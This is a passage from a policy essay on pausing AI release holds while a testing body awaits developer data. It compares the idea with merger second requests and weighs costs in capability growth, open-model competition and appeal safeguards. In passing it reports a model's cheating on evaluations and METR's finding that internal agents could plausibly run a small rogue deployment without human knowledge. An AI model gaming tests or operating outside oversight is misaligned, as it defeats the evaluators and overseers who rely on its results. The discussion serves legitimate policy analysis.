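| Fixed 45-day extension | Day 75 (35) | Day 75 (15) | Day 75 (0) |

Without a pause, the developer can release the model 30 days before the data exist. Pausing the clock, as a second request does, guarantees the testing body a full month with the data but triples the length of the hold.

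If the answer takes 40 days, the capped pause ends 20 days sooner than the second-request pause, but it leaves the testing body 10 days to study the data, which may be too few. The capped pause also gives the testing body a reason to ask early. If the testing body had asked on day 5, the hold would still have ended on day 70, but it would have had 25 days with the data. Under the second-request rule, it would have had 30 days in either case, so asking late would not have shortened its time with the data.

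A fixed extension gives the developer a known end date but no reason to answer before then. If the answer takes 60 days, the hold ends on day 75 under both the cap and the extension, five days before the data arrive. The developer can still wait out the hold without answering, but the wait is longer. To prevent this, the rule would have to bar release while a demand is unanswered. For example, the submission could lapse, as medical device notifications do.

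### What the delay costs in AI progress

A month matters more in AI than in most mergers. METR's estimate, from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, is that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the growth during a delay is:

Growth in time horizon = 2^(months of delay ÷ 3.6)

| Delay | Months | Growth in the best models' time horizon |
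|---|---|---|
| 30-day hold | 1.0 | 1.2 times |
| Extra 60 days from the second-request pause in the example | 2.0 | 1.5 times |
| 60–90 days to comply with a merger second request, plus the final 30 days | 3.0–3.9 | 1.8–2.1 times |
| Average merger investigation, first half of 2026 | 9.1 | 5.8 times |
| Average merger investigation with an announced outcome, 2025 | 12.3 | 10.7 times |

The last two rows use Akin Gump's averages. If the best model could do 10-hour tasks when a nine-month hold began, the best model when the hold ended could do tasks of about 58 hours. Merging companies expect to benefit from their deal for years, so a nine-month delay may cost them only a small part of the deal's value, but a model held for nine months might be obsolete before its release.

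These figures are rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. A 10% error in the doubling time, in either direction, would change the 5.8 to between 4.9 and 7.0. The time horizons were less certain, and one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3.

A time horizon 5.8 times as long also does not make a model 5.8 times as useful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the forecasts were 33 times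 OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The table therefore probably overstates how much practical work a delay would hold up. Even if the effect is much smaller, a hold as long as a typical merger investigation would be hard to justify for most models.

### The arguments for and against

As with mergers, the main argument for pausing the clock is that a developer could not escape the hold by delaying its answer. Without a pause, a developer that answered late or incompletely could release its model when the hold expired, just as if the model had passed the tests.

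Opponents of the pause can reply that the testing body could prevent stalling by rejecting a submission that lacked the data, as CFIUS can. But this might not be any quicker. If the developer resubmitted the model with the data on day 60, a new 30-day hold would end on day 90, as it would under the second-request pause.

Opponents worry most about an endless delay, because the testing body would both ask the questions and judge the answers. Supporters can accept a time limit, but some questions may still be open when it expires. Some would rather keep the model on hold. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that a developer stop further development or deployment until any dispute about whether its safeguards are adequate is resolved. The proposal sets no time limit for such disputes.

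Another objection is that test methods are unsettled. Waiting 40 days for more data would not have settled how METR should count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. Supporters can answer that the tests revealed the cheating, which is worth knowing before a release even if nobody can turn it into a reliable score. They can also argue that waiting for perfect methods is risky. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can lock in ineffective rules, while acting too late can leave people exposed to serious harm. These arguments favour a release hold that demands logs and other raw evidence rather than a particular score.

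An understaffed testing body might use the pause to manage its queue. ARI supports a large government role in testing but expects government examiners to struggle with the volume of work as the number of developers and risks grows. Supporters of the pause could respond that the body should hire more people. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, which already have technical staff and secure facilities. Liu accepts that adding an outside assessor would take time and resources but thinks this is manageable.

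Finally, a hold in the US would not cover every competing model. AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If a US developer waited nine months, customers might be able to download a comparable model that no US testing body had reviewed. The developer would then have lost its lead, and the delay would not have kept the capability from anyone.

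Supporters have a partial answer if the pause is short. Even with a gap of only four months, the developer would be about six weeks ahead after a 75-day hold and about a month ahead after 90 days. Companies could also use the time to fix weaknesses the model might exploit. But the gap is shrinking, so a cap that seems safe in 2026 may be too long a year later. The shrinking gap is a better argument for limiting a pause than for having none.

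### Where the merger comparison weakens

Second requests are rare, but demands for more evaluation data might not be, because reviewers would have far fewer cases. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists five developers that have agreed to let CAISI test models before release: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. If each released four covered models a year, CAISI would review 20, compared with about 2,000 merger filings.

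At the overall merger rate of 2.1%, a reviewer of AI releases would demand more data about once every two and a half years. At the 2025 rate for deals worth more than $10 billion, it would make about four demands a year. If it acted more like the FDA, which by one estimate puts two-thirds of medical device notifications on hold, it would make 13 a year.

The higher figures seem more likely. All the models would be among the most capable, and testers have already asked for information beyond access to the model in several of the reviews described above. If most models receive a demand, a 30-day hold with a second-request pause would usually last about 90 days. It would make more sense to ask every developer for standard records at the start and pause the clock only for unexpected problems.

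Models also change during a review. When testers find a weakness, the developer may fix it, and the earlier results then apply to a version it no longer plans to release. If every fix led to a new demand for data, a developer could lose time by making its model safer. The testing body could study one frozen version and repeat a few important tests on the final one. But some questions are about the company more than any single version. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic assessments of a whole company "much more promising" than assessments of one model at release for detecting misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend.

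Merging companies cannot combine their businesses during the waiting period, whereas a developer might keep using its model internally during a release hold. In its 2026 progress report on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR found it plausible that agents inside these companies had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also found that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. A longer hold on public release would not reduce this risk. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) similarly notes that risks now emerge during development.

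Internal use also weakens the developer's incentive to answer the demand. The developer loses sales during a pause but can still use the model to build its successor. Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. A long pause could therefore widen the gap between the developer's models and those available to the public.

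Some developers already limit internal use of their models. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed a model's release by six weeks to improve its safeguards and restricted employees' access in the meantime (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied by January. OpenAI requires an alignment test before wider internal use of its Astra model, according to Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). ARI would go further and treat internal use as deployment. Under that rule, a pause would give the developer a much stronger reason to answer, but a slow testing body could also do far more damage to the developer's research.

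The harm from a mistaken release also depends on how the developer releases the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and the developer cannot get them back. If users reach the model through the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw access, as Anthropic did in June. A completed merger is between these two cases, because a court can order the companies to separate, but that may take years.

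For a hosted model, a limited release may be better than a complete hold. At the US government's request, OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6 for a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). The government wanted to approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). General release followed 13 days later, on 9 July (Enterprise DNA, *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed*). A testing body could use a period like this to collect evidence from real use while the developer still earned some revenue. But withdrawing a model would not undo a cyberattack already carried out with it, so some models might still need a full hold.

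The case for a pause is strongest for highly capable models with downloadable weights, but pausing their release is politically difficult. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and says most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. A longer pause limited to the few open models at the frontier would avoid much of this objection.

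### What safeguards a pause would need

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for "a fair and clearly defined procedure" for restricting or pausing a model's deployment. A demand for data that stopped the clock on a release hold would also need such a procedure.

A demand should stop the clock only if it is narrow, limited to existing records and tests that the developer must run. The testing body should explain in writing which risk each item concerns. It is harder to decide whether the demand can include records about the whole company, such as how AI is speeding up its research, because these may be both the most revealing records and the most sensitive. The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it out of concern that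 it could help other developers. A testing body would need strict confidentiality rules like those for merger filings, and much of this material might fit better in periodic reviews.

The number of demands is contested too. A limit of one would stop the testing body from adding questions whenever it wanted more time, but the merger agencies' experience suggests it would then ask for everything at once. One main demand and one follow-up, limited to problems that the first answer revealed, might be a reasonable compromise. Both should share a single cap on pause time so that the follow-up doesn't give the testing body a second full pause.

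The completion test should be easier to agree on. The developer would certify what it had supplied and list what was missing. The testing body would have perhaps five business days to identify deficiencies, and the clock would restart if it found none in that time. The testing body could not reject an answer just because the results were worrying or unconvincing. Such results would be reasons to recommend changes or, if the law allowed it, to block the release.

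A 45-day cap on the pause would have covered the 40-day test in the example, and is slightly longer than Anthropic's six-week delay. Combined with a 30-day hold, it would limit the total to 75 days if the clock resumed where it stopped. That is about six weeks less than the low end of AISI's estimate for open models, which is four months. The 45-day figure is only a starting point, because nobody has published data on how long developers take to answer such demands.

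The main disagreement will probably be about what happens when the cap runs out. OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release its model if CAISI was late, while ARI's would stop deployment until any dispute about safeguards was resolved. The outcome could depend on which side had failed to finish. If the developer hadn't answered the request for more data, its submission would lapse and it would have to start again before releasing the model. If it had answered but the testing body wasn't ready, the hold would end unless the government obtained an emergency order. ARI's version of such an order would expire after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

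Developers would also need a quick appeal to someone outside the team that made the demand. The FTC's internal appeal can take ten business days, or about two weeks, nearly half of a 30-day hold. If the clock stayed stopped during the appeal, many developers would probably give in to the demand, as merging companies seem to do. Appeals would be more worthwhile if those days counted towards the hold when the developer won.

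It is less clear who should hear the appeal. A court would be independent but might be slow and lack technical expertise. The outside assessors proposed by the Federation of American Scientists could help with the expertise, though government agencies would still make the final decisions. The Federation also criticises the June executive order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. An official with both roles would not be a convincing judge of an appeal.

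Secrecy would make any appeal harder, because a developer cannot easily argue that a demand is unnecessary if it doesn't know what the testing body is trying to decide. The Trump administration has refused to release key documents about its testing framework, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).
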